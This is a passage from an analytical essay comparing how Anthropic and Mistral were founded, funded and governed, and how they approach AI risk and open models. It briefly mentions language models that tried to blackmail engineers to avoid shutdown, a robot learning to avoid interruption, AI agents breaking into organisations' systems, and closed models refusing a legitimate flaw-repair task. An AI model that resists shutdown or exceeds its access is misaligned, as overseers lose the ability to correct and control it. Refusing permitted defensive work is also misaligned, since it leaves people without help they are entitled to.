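Amodei's accounts came later and put more weight on safety. He told Fortune in 2023 that his group had come out of the GPT-2 and GPT-3 work strongly believing that models would keep improving with more computing power, and that scaling also needed alignment work, which tries to make a model's aims match what its developers intend. In 2024 he told the podcaster Lex Fridman that the group had not left over Microsoft's investment or over selling products, since he had helped commercialise GPT-3 himself. He thought it was unproductive to keep arguing with someone else's vision. In 2025 he told the journalist Alex Kantrowitz that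 the leaders of an AI company have to be trustworthy people with sincere motives.

Ilya Sutskever, who stayed at OpenAI, recalled a power struggle. In a 2025 deposition for Elon Musk's lawsuit, he said Amodei had wanted to run all of OpenAI's research and have Greg Brockman fired. Both accounts may be true, because someone who distrusts a lab's leaders on safety has good reason to want more control over the lab. Altman's note also seems to conflict with Amodei's claim that commerce had nothing to do with the split, though people can dislike how a lab sells its products without objecting to sales.

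The two sides had read the same warnings about AGI and knew the same people. The Bay Area may have given them their shared concern, and California law let the founders compete with OpenAI immediately, but the two sides split over whom to trust to act on that concern.

### Investors who feared AGI

Anthropic's first two funding rounds came largely from people who already worried about AI. Jaan Tallinn, an early investor in DeepMind, led the first in May 2021, which raised $124 million. Dustin Moskovitz and Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, also took part. Sam Bankman-Fried led the second in April 2022. His companies supplied roughly $500 million of the $580 million it raised.

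Tallinn lived in Estonia and Bankman-Fried ran his cryptocurrency exchange from the Bahamas. They knew of Anthropic through effective altruism and the wider circle of people who feared AGI. That circle was most concentrated around the Bay Area, but Anthropic could also raise money from members who lived elsewhere.

With $704 million and investors whose beliefs made them patient, Anthropic could go two years without a public product, study the inner workings of neural networks and keep a finished chatbot off the market. An ordinary venture fund might have thought that holding back the chatbot threw away a lead. An investor who thinks a careless company could cause a catastrophe has a reason to accept a smaller profit from a careful one, while a fund that manages pension money usually has to put returns first.

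Bankman-Fried shared beliefs with Anthropic's founders, but he was not a reliable investor. Amodei has said that Anthropic gave him non-voting shares and kept him off the board because of warning signs about him. His exchange, FTX, collapsed in November 2022, and he went to prison for fraud. The administrators sold the stake in 2024 for about $1.3 billion. The largest buyer was an Abu Dhabi fund with no known interest in AI safety.

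In May 2023, six months after ChatGPT's launch, the conventional venture firm Spark Capital led a $450 million round and accepted a new trust with power over the board. This weakens the case that only believers would have tolerated Anthropic's governance. Believers were probably necessary in 2021, when the company had nothing to sell, but by 2023 other investors wanted a stake enough to accept unusual rules.

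Google bought a stake in Anthropic for about $300 million around the end of 2022 and agreed in October 2023 to invest up to $2 billion more. Amazon promised up to $4 billion in September 2023 and another $4 billion in November 2024. Neither got a board seat, and *Anthropic’s dual-class share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) lists both among the holders of non-voting shares. They still have leverage, because Anthropic depends on their chips and data centres. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) puts Anthropic's commitments to buy computing power at roughly $800 billion, or about twelve years of revenue at the rate of the third quarter of 2026, when it took in $16.8 billion. Anthropic has to keep selling to meet those commitments, whatever its shareholders believe.

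### The public benefit corporation

Anthropic is a public benefit corporation registered in Delaware. It filed its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) in October, before selling shares to the public. According to the filing, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people whom the company's conduct materially affects, and a stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit.

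*Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (Ortutay, 2026) includes an example from the law professor Stavros Gadinis of when public benefit corporation status could matter. Musk's 2022 bid for Twitter was so high that refusing it would have breached the directors' duty to shareholders, even if they had thought him the wrong person to police public debate. Directors of a public benefit corporation could have considered the public interest as well as the price.

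The form allows directors to sacrifice profit but hardly forces them to. In Delaware, only shareholders with large enough holdings can sue directors for failing to balance these interests, so most of the people Anthropic promises to benefit cannot sue. Public benefit is also much harder to measure than profit. In one of the few criticisms of Anthropic that is explicitly about place, Sarah Kreps, who directs Cornell University's Tech Policy Institute, told Ortutay that people inside the "Silicon Valley bubble" might not even ask the right questions about public benefit.

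Anthropic was never a charity, so no official has the power over its promises that two attorneys general used over OpenAI's in 2025. The two labs are in the same city and both are registered in Delaware, but they have quite different public oversight because their founders chose different legal forms.

### The Long-Term Benefit Trust

The founders wanted somebody besides shareholders to choose the directors, so in 2023 they set up the Long-Term Benefit Trust, a group of trustees with no financial stake in the company. The trust could elect one director at first and a majority later, as time passed and Anthropic raised more money. A large enough supermajority of shareholders could change the arrangement without the trustees' consent. *Anthropic's corporate structure* (loops, 2026) points out that Anthropic has not published the trust agreement, so outsiders cannot check how large that supermajority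 must be.

The first five trustees included Paul Christiano, the former OpenAI safety researcher, and three people who ran charities with ties to effective altruism. Lichtenberg lists the four trustees in office in October 2026, when a fifth seat was empty:

- Neil "Buddy" Shah, who runs a global health charity and used to be a managing director of GiveWell
- Richard Fontaine, the head of a national security think tank
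- Ben Bernanke, a former chairman of the Federal Reserve
- Christopher Stubbs, a Harvard physicist

None of the trust's current members is an AI safety researcher, and most made their careers on the East Coast. Mowshowitz calls the trust a good governance body but not an AI safety body. The Bay Area safety network helped start the trust but no longer supplies most of its members.

Anthropic sold shares to the public for the first time in November 2026. The structure in its filing allows investors to own most of the company without controlling it.

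| Share class | Holder | Votes | Share of profits |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | The public, founders and other investors | One per share, but never more than 49.9% in total | Yes |
| F (one share) | A company owned by seven founders | 50.1% on general matters | No |
| T (one share) | The trust | Elects a majority of directors | No |
| E | Employees other than the founders | Certain limited matters | No |
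| N | Mainly business partners, such as Amazon and Google | None, unless the law requires it | Yes |

The founders' share gave Anthropic's leaders extra votes for the first time, according to The Information's *Anthropic Prepares Supervoting Power for Founders as it Readies for Mega-IPO*. If most of the founders cannot agree on how to use it, its votes follow those of the class A shareholders. The share disappears once the group has had fewer than three of its seven founders for 90 days. Dina (2026), in *Ben Mann is missing from the seven founders who will control Anthropic*, notes that the group leaves out Mann, though the company still considers it fair to call him a co-founder. After the founders have gone, directors will serve staggered three-year terms, which slows any takeover of the board, according to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*

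If Anthropic's trustees thought a new model was too dangerous to release and its managers disagreed, the trustees could not stop the release themselves. According to *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026), the filing gives them no authority over daily management or strategy. They could replace the three directors they elect directly, but those directors would need a fourth vote on the seven-member board. Other shareholders, led by the founders, elect three more. The trust nominates the seventh, but Ortutay reports that nobody can appoint or remove that director without the consent of the board's nominating committee, which the founders are likely to control.

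The trust's power helps explain how the founders can control that committee. Because the trust can elect most of the board, Nasdaq treats Anthropic as a "controlled company" and does not require an independent nominating committee. Anthropic used the exemption to put its president, Daniela Amodei, on the committee. The consent rule may be new. A few weeks before the filing, loops described four directors elected by the trust, which would have been a clear majority.

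The trustees may have other powers. Bilanz's *Wer bei Anthropic vor dem Börsengang wirklich mitbestimmt* (2026), a translated Wall Street Journal article, reports that they can block some important decisions under terms that Anthropic had not disclosed. Mowshowitz, however, reads the filing as letting the founders and employees together overrule the trust.

In *As Anthropic Goes Public*, Stokel-Walker (2026) recalled OpenAI's 2023 crisis and asked who at Anthropic could say no when profit and mission collide. OpenAI's board had the power to dismiss its chief executive, but the dismissal did not last because the staff sided with him. Anthropic's structure makes a similar revolt less likely, mainly because it gives the founders and employees more of the formal power. That should make the company more stable, but it also makes the trust a weaker check on the founders.

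### The Responsible Scaling Policy

In September 2023 Anthropic published its Responsible Scaling Policy, the first frontier safety framework from a leading lab. The idea owed a good deal to the nearby Alignment Research Center in Berkeley, which Paul Christiano had founded after leaving OpenAI.

Anthropic modelled the policy on the safety levels that laboratories use for dangerous germs. Level 2 covered the models of the day, which showed early signs of dangerous knowledge but offered little that a search engine could not. Level 3 covered models that would substantially raise the risk of catastrophic misuse, for instance by helping somebody make a biological weapon, or that showed a basic ability to act on their own. In its first version, the policy worked as follows:

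1. Anthropic tested a model for signs of the next level whenever the effective computing power behind it grew fourfold, and at least every three months.
2. If the model showed those signs, Anthropic had to apply that level's safeguards against theft of the model and misuse by customers.
3. If the safeguards were not ready, Anthropic had to pause training or hold back the release until they were.
4. Any change to the policy needed the board's approval, after consultation with the trust.

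The third step mattered most, because it meant that Anthropic would have to delay its products if its safety work fell behind. Critics objected that Anthropic set the thresholds, ran the tests and judged the results itself. Anthropic had also not yet worked out what Level 4 would require.

The policy affected at least one launch. In May 2025, Anthropic could not rule out that Claude Opus 4 needed Level 3 safeguards, so it released the model with tighter security and extra filters against requests about chemical and biological weapons.

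### What Anthropic published and what it held back

Anthropic explained its publication policy in *Core Views on AI Safety*, a March 2023 essay. The company would publish safety research so that other labs could use it. It generally would not publish work that made models more capable, because it did not want to speed up progress.

Safety research is hard to separate from research that improves commercial products. Constitutional AI, a training method that Anthropic published in December 2022, is an example. A model writes an answer, criticises it against a written principle and revises it, and is then trained on the revised answers. In a second stage, an AI system compares pairs of answers in place of a person. Its choices train a reward model much like the one that OpenAI and DeepMind had built from human preferences in 2017. The method takes far less human labour to make a chatbot less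 harmful, and it also makes a good commercial chatbot cheaper to build.

Anthropic's most costly act of restraint was holding back the first version of Claude. It trained the model in the spring of 2022 and used it for safety research instead of releasing it. Its leaders have said they feared that a launch would set off a race. The race began anyway when OpenAI launched ChatGPT that November, and Anthropic released Claude in March 2023.

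Holding Claude back delayed the race by a few months at most and gave OpenAI the chance to define the market. The decision is still meaningful evidence of what the founders believed, because they gave up something valuable before any law required it or any customer asked for it. Their first investors also had to go along with it, which is perhaps the best example of what those investors would accept because of their beliefs.

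Anthropic's restraint did not last. In a 2023 investor pitch obtained by TechCrunch, it proposed to build a model ten times more capable than the best of the time, and predicted that the companies with the best models in 2025 and 2026 might be too far ahead for anyone to catch. This pitch is hard to reconcile with a wish not to speed up AI progress. When Claude 3 beat GPT-4 on many standard tests in March 2024, some of Anthropic's early supporters complained that they had understood the company would not push the frontier, though its published documents contained no such promise.

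Anthropic still keeps its methods secret, but this is no longer good evidence of caution. OpenAI, which also has shareholders and competitors, keeps its best training methods secret too. Once a lab sells models, it would keep its methods secret whether it wanted to protect trade secrets or slow the race, so outsiders cannot tell which motive it has.

### Revising the scaling policy

Anthropic has loosened the scaling policy several times. In October 2024 it allowed longer gaps between full rounds of testing. In May 2025, shortly before it released Claude Opus 4, it narrowed the Level 3 security standard so that it no longer covered theft by some employees with access to the relevant systems.

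The biggest change came in February 2026, when Anthropic dropped its promise to stop on its own whenever its safeguards were not ready. The new version separated what Anthropic would do alone from what it thought the whole industry should do, and added regular public reports on risk. Kaplan told TIME that Anthropic would not help anyone by stopping training while competitors raced ahead.

Kaplan's argument has some force, since a pause by the most careful lab could leave less careful ones in front. But Anthropic also had competitors in 2023, when it made the promise. The main difference by 2026 was that keeping the promise might soon have been expensive. The original policy required Anthropic to consult the trust on any change, but consultation was not enough to preserve the policy's central commitment.

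### The dispute with the Pentagon

Anthropic also came under pressure that week to abandon a different promise. Its contract with the US Defense Department, worth up to $200 million, barred the use of Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or for fully autonomous weapons. The defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, demanded that the company allow any lawful use, but Amodei refused. He supported most military uses of AI but argued that current models were not reliable enough to select and attack targets without a person involved.

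President Trump then ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth declared the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that an enemy might use to sabotage or spy on American systems. According to *Anthropic Confidentially Files for What Could Be the Largest IPO Ever*, he acted under two laws, and Anthropic challenged him in two courts. In March a federal judge in San Francisco suspended one of the measures, finding that it was probably retaliation for protected speech. In April an appeals court in Washington left the other in force while the case continued.

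OpenAI announced its own agreement with the Pentagon on the day Hegseth acted against Anthropic. The two labs' employees were less divided than their executives, and hundreds of people at OpenAI and Google signed a letter supporting Anthropic's limits. San Francisco may have shaped what the researchers thought, but it did not lead their executives to the same decisions.

The refusal is the strongest evidence that Anthropic will keep a promise even when doing so hurts its business. This promise was easier to keep than one to pause training would have been, however. Anthropic lost one customer, the Pentagon, and the supply-chain label threatened sales to others, but the dispute also won it public sympathy. During a long pause, Anthropic could have lost its place among the leading labs.

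### Six weeks in November

In September 2026 Amodei called for AI companies to slow down. He wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026) that risk prevention needed time to keep up with capabilities. Mowshowitz concluded from the October filing that Anthropic would not slow down alone, though it would give outside evaluators access to the company. A month later, Anthropic did slow down slightly on its own.

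*Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) quotes the announcement from Amodei's second essay on the subject. Anthropic had postponed the pretraining (the first and largest stage of training) of its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January, to improve the model's alignment and the security of its parameters. Amodei wrote that no incident had prompted the decision. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reports that more than 100 staff moved to safety work and that Amodei asked Congress for rules on AI.

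This resembles what the 2023 policy had required, except that Anthropic's leaders did it by choice. Amodei called six weeks "very substantial" because American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. But a delay that erases a good part of one company's lead may hardly slow the industry, because its rivals keep working.

### Did Anthropic speed up the race?

In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, the political scientist Dave Karpf (2026) thought Amodei was the wrong person to set the pace. He agreed that commercial incentives could drive a race to the bottom, but pointed out that Anthropic was winning that race and preparing to sell shares. He doubted that the industry should police itself, even if Amodei's concern was genuine. Mowshowitz adds that the business plan in the filing depends on using AI to improve AI, which is the process Amodei wants to limit.

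Amodei's defence is what he calls a "Race to the Top". In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) argues that a successful company with good safety practices puts pressure on others to copy them. When researchers join Anthropic because of a particular practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down, and he says those companies then become much more interested in it. He admits that this works best for the leading company and that being ahead also accelerates the field.

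There is some evidence for the theory. OpenAI and Google DeepMind published frontier safety frameworks within eight months of Anthropic's policy. But the same mechanism can spread weaker standards, because a rival that declines to promise a pause can now point to Anthropic. Amodei also concedes the critics' main factual point, that Anthropic's success has made AI advance faster. He and the critics still disagree about whether Anthropic's safety research and example have been worth the lost time, and nobody can observe how the other labs would have behaved without Anthropic.

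In *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, Mowshowitz (2026) complains that Amodei asserts, without really arguing for it, that AI will turn out well if everyone does their job. Amodei's remaining promise depends on that belief, because he writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to think that building AI safely was impossible. The founders and the managers they support would largely decide when that point had come, and the trust has no clear power to decide for them.

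## Mistral and the Paris research community

Facebook opened an AI research lab in Paris in June 2015, eight years before Mistral was founded. It was a branch of Facebook AI Research (FAIR), which Yann LeCun had started in New York in 2013. LeCun grew up near Paris and earned his doctorate there before moving to North America. He did much of the early work on the neural networks that recognise images, and he shared the 2018 Turing Award, computing's highest prize, with Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio.

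### Facebook's Paris lab

Facebook's Paris lab began with about half a dozen researchers and relied on French universities for many of those who joined later. Under a state scheme called CIFRE, a company employs a doctoral student for three years while a public laboratory supervises the thesis, and the government pays part of the cost. In January 2018 Facebook promised the lab another €10 million and planned to increase the number of doctoral students there from 10 to 40. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix, who later co-founded Mistral, both wrote their theses at the lab, Lample jointly with Sorbonne University and Lacroix with the École des Ponts, an engineering school.

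Joint doctorates gave the lab a practical reason to publish. French students defend their theses in public and need papers to get academic jobs, so a lab that kept its research secret would have struggled to train forty of them. But the whole field was publishing freely in those years, so French universities only reinforced an existing habit.

The lab's most influential release was LLaMA, a family of language models that Facebook, by then called Meta, announced in February 2023. Most of the 14 researchers credited on the paper worked in Paris, including Lample and Lacroix. Meta gave the parameters only to approved researchers for non-commercial use, but somebody posted them online within about a week. Two American senators wrote to Meta to complain that it had taken too few precautions. No obvious disaster followed, which probably made it easier for the same researchers to release their next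 model without restrictions.

### LeCun's case against existential risk

LeCun has argued for years that people who fear AI will wipe out humanity confuse intelligence with a wish to dominate. In a 2019 essay in *Scientific American*, he and the neuroscientist Anthony Zador wrote that humans seek power because they evolved in social groups where status helped them survive. A machine has no such history, they argued, and will have only the goals its designers build into it. LeCun often mentions orangutans, which are very clever but live mostly alone and show little interest in dominating others.

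He adds that language models are a poor route to human-level intelligence, because they learn from text and understand little about the physical world. He says better systems will come gradually and engineers will make them safe as they go, as they did with jet engines. He therefore sees little sense in designing safeguards for a machine nobody knows how to build.

The main reply is that a machine doesn't need to want power to behave as if it did. Stuart Russell, the Berkeley computer scientist, made this argument to LeCun in a public Facebook exchange in 2019. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to stop people from switching it off, because it can't fetch the coffee once it is off. Safety researchers call this instrumental convergence, meaning that very different goals lead to some of the same intermediate steps, such as staying switched on and acquiring resources. LeCun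 answered that only a foolish designer would give a robot such a goal without safeguards, and that a designer who noticed a problem could correct it.

They therefore disagree mainly about how reliably engineers can specify goals and notice mistakes in time. Orseau and Armstrong's 2016 example of a warehouse robot supports Russell's view on specifying goals, since the robot could learn to avoid interruption without being given that aim. Hinton thinks noticing mistakes in time has become urgent too. Digital Watch's *Are we creating alien beings?* (2025) reports that he disputed LeCun's optimism by pointing to language models that had tried to blackmail engineers to avoid shutdown, and that he put the chance of catastrophic harm to humanity within 20 years at 20%.

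This argument doesn't divide neatly by country. LeCun, Hinton and Bengio built the same field together but reached very different conclusions about its dangers, and LeCun and Bengio, both born in France, are on opposite sides. LeCun did postdoctoral research in Hinton's group in Toronto. Bengio, who was born in Paris and works in Montreal, chairs the International AI Safety Report. According to Globethics' *Safety vs Innovation?*, the report's 2026 edition includes loss of control among its main risks.

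### From two American employers to one French company

Arthur Mensch, Mistral's chief executive, came from DeepMind's Paris office, the other large American-owned lab in the city. McKinsey's *Creating a European AI unicorn* describes him as a scientist by training, with a doctorate in machine learning and brain imaging. He joined DeepMind in late 2020, two years after the Paris office opened, and stayed until he founded Mistral with Lample and Lacroix in April 2023. The three had known one another since they were students, and Mensch and Lample both attended the École Polytechnique, France's best-known engineering school. Mensch still goes back to talk to students there about entrepreneurship.

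Mensch brought valuable technical knowledge from DeepMind. He was one of the lead authors of a 2022 paper, usually known by the name of its model, Chinchilla, on how to spend a fixed budget of computing power. The computing needed to train a language model is roughly

*C* = 6*ND*

where *N* is the number of parameters and *D* is the number of tokens, or fragments of words, that the model learns from. Most labs had been making *N* very large. The DeepMind team trained more than 400 models and found that *N* and *D* should grow in proportion, at around 20 tokens per parameter. Chinchilla had 70 billion parameters and learned from 1.4 trillion tokens. It beat DeepMind's earlier Gopher, which had 280 billion parameters but only 300 billion tokens, for a similar amount of computing.

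The LLaMA team went further and trained small models for much longer than the Chinchilla rule suggests, because a company trains a model once but pays to run it every time somebody uses it. LLaMA's 13-billion-parameter version outperformed GPT-3 on most tests at less than a tenth of the size. Mistral's founders thus knew from both employers how a small company could make a good model cheaply.

Mensch kept much less of DeepMind's outlook. DeepMind's founders aimed to build AGI, feared it, and tried to limit who could control it. Mensch rejects both the goal and the fear. DeepMind's sale to Google in 2014 included a promise not to use its technology for weapons, whereas Mistral leaves such decisions to its customers. The Assemblée nationale's *Compte rendu n° 42* (2026) records Mensch's view, given under oath to a French parliamentary inquiry in May 2026, that a company lacks the democratic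 legitimacy to tell an army how to use its tools. Mistral explains how reliable the tools are, and the army decides how to use them. Defence brings in 10 to 15% of Mistral's revenue, according to AFP's *Mistral says would not interfere if its AI is used* (2026).

Mensch's case is weak evidence that place mattered more than employer. His views are closer to those of LeCun's lab, where he never worked, than to those of DeepMind, his former employer. But he worked in DeepMind's small Paris office, while its safety team was in London, so he may never have absorbed the company's views. He also chose to leave. Laurent Orseau moved from an academic post in Paris to DeepMind's early safety team in London, so a research career in Paris did not prevent an interest in AGI safety.

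### American money and a former minister

Mistral had no product and had barely started hiring when it raised its first funding. Californian firms led its first two rounds, and another American firm led the third.

| Date | Amount | Lead investors | Value of the company |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 2023 | €105 million | Lightspeed (US) | About €240 million |
| December 2023 | €385 million | Andreessen Horowitz (US) | About €1.9 billion |
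| June 2024 | €600 million | General Catalyst (US) | €5.8 billion |
| September 2025 | €1.7 billion | ASML, the Dutch maker of chip-making machines | €11.7 billion |
| September 2026 | €3 billion | Samsung (South Korea) and the Scaleup Europe Fund | Over €21 billion |

French investors took part from the beginning, including the telecoms billionaire Xavier Niel, the shipping magnate Rodolphe Saadé and the state investment bank Bpifrance. The European Commission's fund joined as a co-lead only in 2026 (Stanciuc, 2026, *Mistral raises €3bn at a €21bn valuation*). Mensch told the inquiry that venture funds held less than 30% of the company, and that he would have been delighted to take money from European ones but there weren't any. He probably meant none large enough to lead such rounds, since several smaller European funds did invest.

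None of these early backers is known for demanding safety commitments, and the founders did not ask for unusual terms. They chose an ordinary company, although since 2019 French law has offered the *société à mission*, a company with a stated social purpose, similar to the American public benefit corporation. French law would have allowed a structure closer to Anthropic's, so the difference came from what the founders wanted.

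Cédric O, France's minister for digital affairs until May 2022, brought political experience to Mistral when he became a co-founding adviser a year later, with a small stake. France's transparency authority had restricted his contacts with former government colleagues for three years. In September 2023 the government appointed him to a committee on generative AI, whose other members included Mensch, LeCun and Gaël Varoquaux, one of Mensch's doctoral supervisors. In its March 2024 report, the committee called for about €5 billion of investment a year.

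This network was as close as the one that linked OpenAI to its funders in San Francisco, but its members feared that France would have no AI of its own, whereas the Bay Area circle feared that AI would escape human control. A seat on the committee put people with an interest in Mistral among the government's official advisers, though it did not give the company control over policy.

### A model without moderation

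Mistral released its first model, Mistral 7B, in September 2023 by posting a download link on Twitter with no explanation. The licence let anyone use, change or sell it. The model had 7 billion parameters, few enough to run on a good laptop, and beat the 13-billion-parameter version of Meta's Llama 2 on every test Mistral reported. Mistral also released a version that followed instructions, and acknowledged that it had no moderation mechanism.

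Paul Röttger, a researcher who tests language models for safety, tried Mistral's model for 20 minutes and wrote that he was shocked by how readily it answered malicious requests. Journalists at the news site 404 Media got it to give advice on murder and arguments for ethnic cleansing. They stressed that Mistral could not take the model back, because copies were already on thousands of computers.

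Defenders replied that a search engine could find the same information, and that Mistral had made a component for developers, who would add their own filters. They also found rival models too cautious. Mistral's technical paper showed Llama 2 refusing to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, even though "kill" is the ordinary term for stopping a program.

As a partial remedy, the paper offered a short text that developers could place before every conversation to tell the model to answer with care and avoid harmful content. With this text in place, Mistral 7B refused all 175 harmful requests in a test set, and its score on a standard test of helpfulness fell only slightly. Developers who wanted a safer chatbot could therefore get one easily, but the text gave no protection against malicious users, who could delete it.

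The critics were right that Mistral had released the model with little protection, although with 7 billion parameters it could do only limited harm. When Meta released Llama 2 two months earlier, it also published the weights, but it had trained the chat version extensively to refuse dangerous requests. Mistral could have done the same and still released open weights, but with a staff of about fifteen, it chose to spend its time on other work.

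### Lobbying over the AI Act

The European Union was then finishing the AI Act, its main law on artificial intelligence. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for companies that train foundation models, the general-purpose systems that others use to build products. Mensch argued that lawmakers should regulate applications instead, since the same model can power a medical tool or a video game. O warned that the law could "kill" Mistral.

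In November 2023 France, Germany and Italy opposed binding rules for foundation models and proposed codes of conduct that would initially carry no penalties. The German government also had a company to protect, Aleph Alpha in Heidelberg, so the position was not unique to France. Negotiators reached a deal on the EU's AI Act on 8 December, the same day that Mistral released its next model, again as just a download link. Three days later President Macron complained that Europe would end up regulating things it no longer produced or invented.

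The final law put some duties on all general-purpose models and heavier ones on those it presumes to carry systemic risk, including any trained with more than 10²⁵ calculations. By the formula above, training the largest LLaMA model took about an eighteenth of that. The law exempted open-weight models below the threshold from most of the paperwork, though their makers still had to respect copyright and summarise their training data. Mistral had failed to keep foundation models out of the law but had secured an exemption that suited its early products well.

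In February 2024, Mistral launched Mistral Large, a model whose parameters it kept secret, and announced a partnership with Microsoft that included a €15 million investment. Some members of the European Parliament felt cheated, because they had made concessions to help an independent European champion of open models. The secret parameters weakened the claim that Mistral had been lobbying for openness, though Microsoft's investment, worth less than 1% of the company, did not make Mistral a front for American interests.

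That May, Mensch told TIME that the law was "very workable", because Mistral already met its requirements. This seems to conflict with O's warning, although O had been speaking about an earlier and stricter draft. By 2026 Mensch was complaining again, this time about overlapping European rules that national authorities enforce differently. He told the inquiry that Mistral needed five people for compliance, which he acknowledged was a small burden for a company of 1,000. His concern about start-ups with no compliance staff is more persuasive.

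### Mensch on open models and AGI

Mensch defends openness on safety as well as commercial grounds. He told TIME that open-source technologies are the safest because open source is the only way people have found to govern software collectively. Outsiders can look for flaws in an operating system, for example, and repair them. He compared a language model to the programming language C, which governments have not banned even though people write malicious software with it. In his view, a model is a neutral tool and only its applications need rules. He saw no risk in releasing models openly and could not foresee a model he would withhold, though Mistral signed the Seoul commitments that month.

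Open models differ from ordinary open-source software in two ways. A programmer can read source code to see what it does, but nobody can read a model's billions of parameters that way. And when someone finds a flaw in an operating system, the maintainers release a fix that most users install, whereas someone who wants to misuse an old model has no reason to replace it and can cheaply retrain it to remove any safeguards its makers added. Openness does let independent researchers study a model and prevents a few companies from controlling access, but these benefits don't show that every model is safe to release.

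Mensch has been equally blunt about AGI. In April 2024, Fortune (2024) reported that he considered the American fascination with it "very religious" and called himself a strong atheist. The remark partly captures the tone of people who talk of creating a godlike mind, but it is a weak argument because most labs use AGI to mean roughly human-level ability. How reverently people discuss such a system also has no bearing on whether anyone can build it or what it would do.

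His 2026 testimony makes the dismissal harder to maintain. He told the inquiry that Mistral's engineers now instruct AI agents instead of writing code themselves. He expected the spread of AI to destroy jobs, strain Europe's electricity supply and greatly widen its trade deficit, and he called the situation explosive. He evidently does not think AI is overrated, and doubts only that it could escape control.

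He has also explained why he thinks his rivals say otherwise. At a summit in New Delhi in February 2026, he called warnings of extreme risk "mostly distraction tactics" and "science fiction", according to *CEO of Mistral AI says warnings about extreme risks of artificial intelligence*. In his view, the real danger was that a few companies could influence how people think and vote, and the executives who talked about extinction owned the tools to exert that influence. That danger is real, but it does not rule out extreme risks. Hinton and Bengio, who do not sell chatbots, give the same warnings as those executives.

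### Falling behind and catching up

Events in 2026 made Mensch's position both more popular and harder to defend. In June, the US government cut off foreign access to Anthropic's most powerful models for two weeks, which alarmed European governments and companies that relied on them. Over the summer, American labs' agents got into real organisations' computer systems in a series of incidents. *'A cover for the negligence'* (Constantin, 2026) quotes Mensch's response that the American safety debate had been a cover for his competitors' negligence. He said customers needed systems to contain their agents, which can "do things that you do not expect".

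Benjamin Pajot, a researcher at the Paris foreign-policy institute Ifri, reached a similar conclusion about one of these incidents. In July, OpenAI's agents hacked Hugging Face, a website where developers share AI models. In *L'IA hors de sa boîte*, Pajot blames incomplete security settings at OpenAI and warns that the big labs could use calls for regulation to capture the regulators. Negligence is a plausible explanation, but it does little to refute LeCun's critics, who had predicted that people would make mistakes with systems whose behaviour they could not fully foresee.

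Mensch seems to have become slightly more cautious in practice, judging by Mistral's latest model. In 2024 he said he could not foresee holding back a model because of its capabilities. On 6 October, Mistral introduced Mistral Large 4 as a preview on its own servers and promised to release the parameters at the end of the month. In the meantime, security specialists and state authorities were testing a version with less moderation and stronger hacking abilities. Delaying a release by a few weeks for testing is far less than withholding a model, but Mistral did not take this precaution with Mistral 7B.

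The same announcement advertised the model's willingness to help. Mistral Large 4 scored 82%, the highest of any model, on a test that requires reproducing a real flaw in open-source software and then repairing it. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra scored near zero because they refused the task. Mistral argues that defenders have to prove that a flaw exists before they can fix it, and that attackers already trick the closed models into helping them. The complaint about refusals is fair, but a company can give verified defenders special access to a closed model and later withdraw that access, which is impossible once a model's parameters are public.

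Mistral has no plans to slow down, despite Amodei's appeal that September. Journal du Net's *Arthur Mensch affirme que Mistral va rattraper les géants américains de l'IA* (2026) reports Mensch's prediction that the company would catch up with the American labs within months. But Le Monde Informatique's *Mistral a-t-il déjà perdu ou compris où se repositionner ?* considers it clearly outpaced, and eNCA's *Mistral AI not French president's 'personal project'* (2026) says its technology lags behind both American and Chinese rivals. A general slowdown might let Mistral catch up, but only if Mistral were exempt.

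### French people who disagree

Paris also has organisations that take existential risk seriously. Students and graduates of the École normale supérieure, one of the country's most selective universities, helped start EffiSciences, an association that ran courses on AI safety. The Centre pour la Sécurité de l'IA (CeSIA) grew out of this group in 2024. CeSIA's *La dernière invention ?* explains the old idea that a machine cleverer than people could design still better machines, and relates it to Anthropic's recent progress towards AI that improves itself. In 2025 CeSIA helped organise an international appeal for "red lines" that no AI developer should cross. SaferAI, another French non-profit, grades AI companies on risk management and put Mistral near the bottom in 2024.

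The French government's position has also been mixed. Macron hosted a summit in February 2025 that changed the focus of an international series from safety to "action", and he used it to announce €109 billion of investment in AI. Ten days earlier his government had set up INESIA, a national institute for evaluating AI systems and their security. Ifri published Pajot's sceptical analysis in October 2026, but in June it had invited Hinton to discuss systemic risks with Mensch, according to Ifri's *AI and Systemic Risks*. Lichtenberg (2026) reports in *The 'godfather of AI' says we're not just creating new beings* that a week before that event Hinton warned that people were creating beings much cleverer than themselves.

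Most of these safety groups were new or did not yet exist when Mistral began, so a founder in Paris in 2023 had far fewer local safety researchers to hire than one in Berkeley or London. But Mensch told the inquiry that his first fifteen or so colleagues worked in both France and England, so Mistral could also have hired safety researchers in London. Mistral eventually formed a security and safety team. Mensch described its work mainly as making generated code secure and helping customers monitor their applications, which is different from studying loss of control.

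### French habits or a latecomer's interest

Mistral's openness partly reflects French academic culture. Mensch told TIME that researchers joined because they missed the days when information circulated freely, and a Mistral executive claimed that more than half of the original Llama team had joined. Former FAIR researchers would have found it natural to release their work. The French state had also supported open models before Mistral existed, by lending a public supercomputer to the international team that trained BLOOM in 2022.

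Mistral's commercial interest as a latecomer explains more of the detail. Mensch told the inquiry that giving models away was a technique for displacing established companies. *Mistral AI CEO denies IPO plans, touts renewed focus on open source* (Goldman, 2025) likewise presents openness as Mistral's way to beat richer competitors. An unknown company with 15 researchers could not outspend OpenAI, but thousands of developers would try a good free model. Once Mistral had customers, it did not give away its best model, and Mensch told TIME that the company had always meant to charge for some premium features. Academic habit alone would not have led Mistral to give away some models and withhold others.

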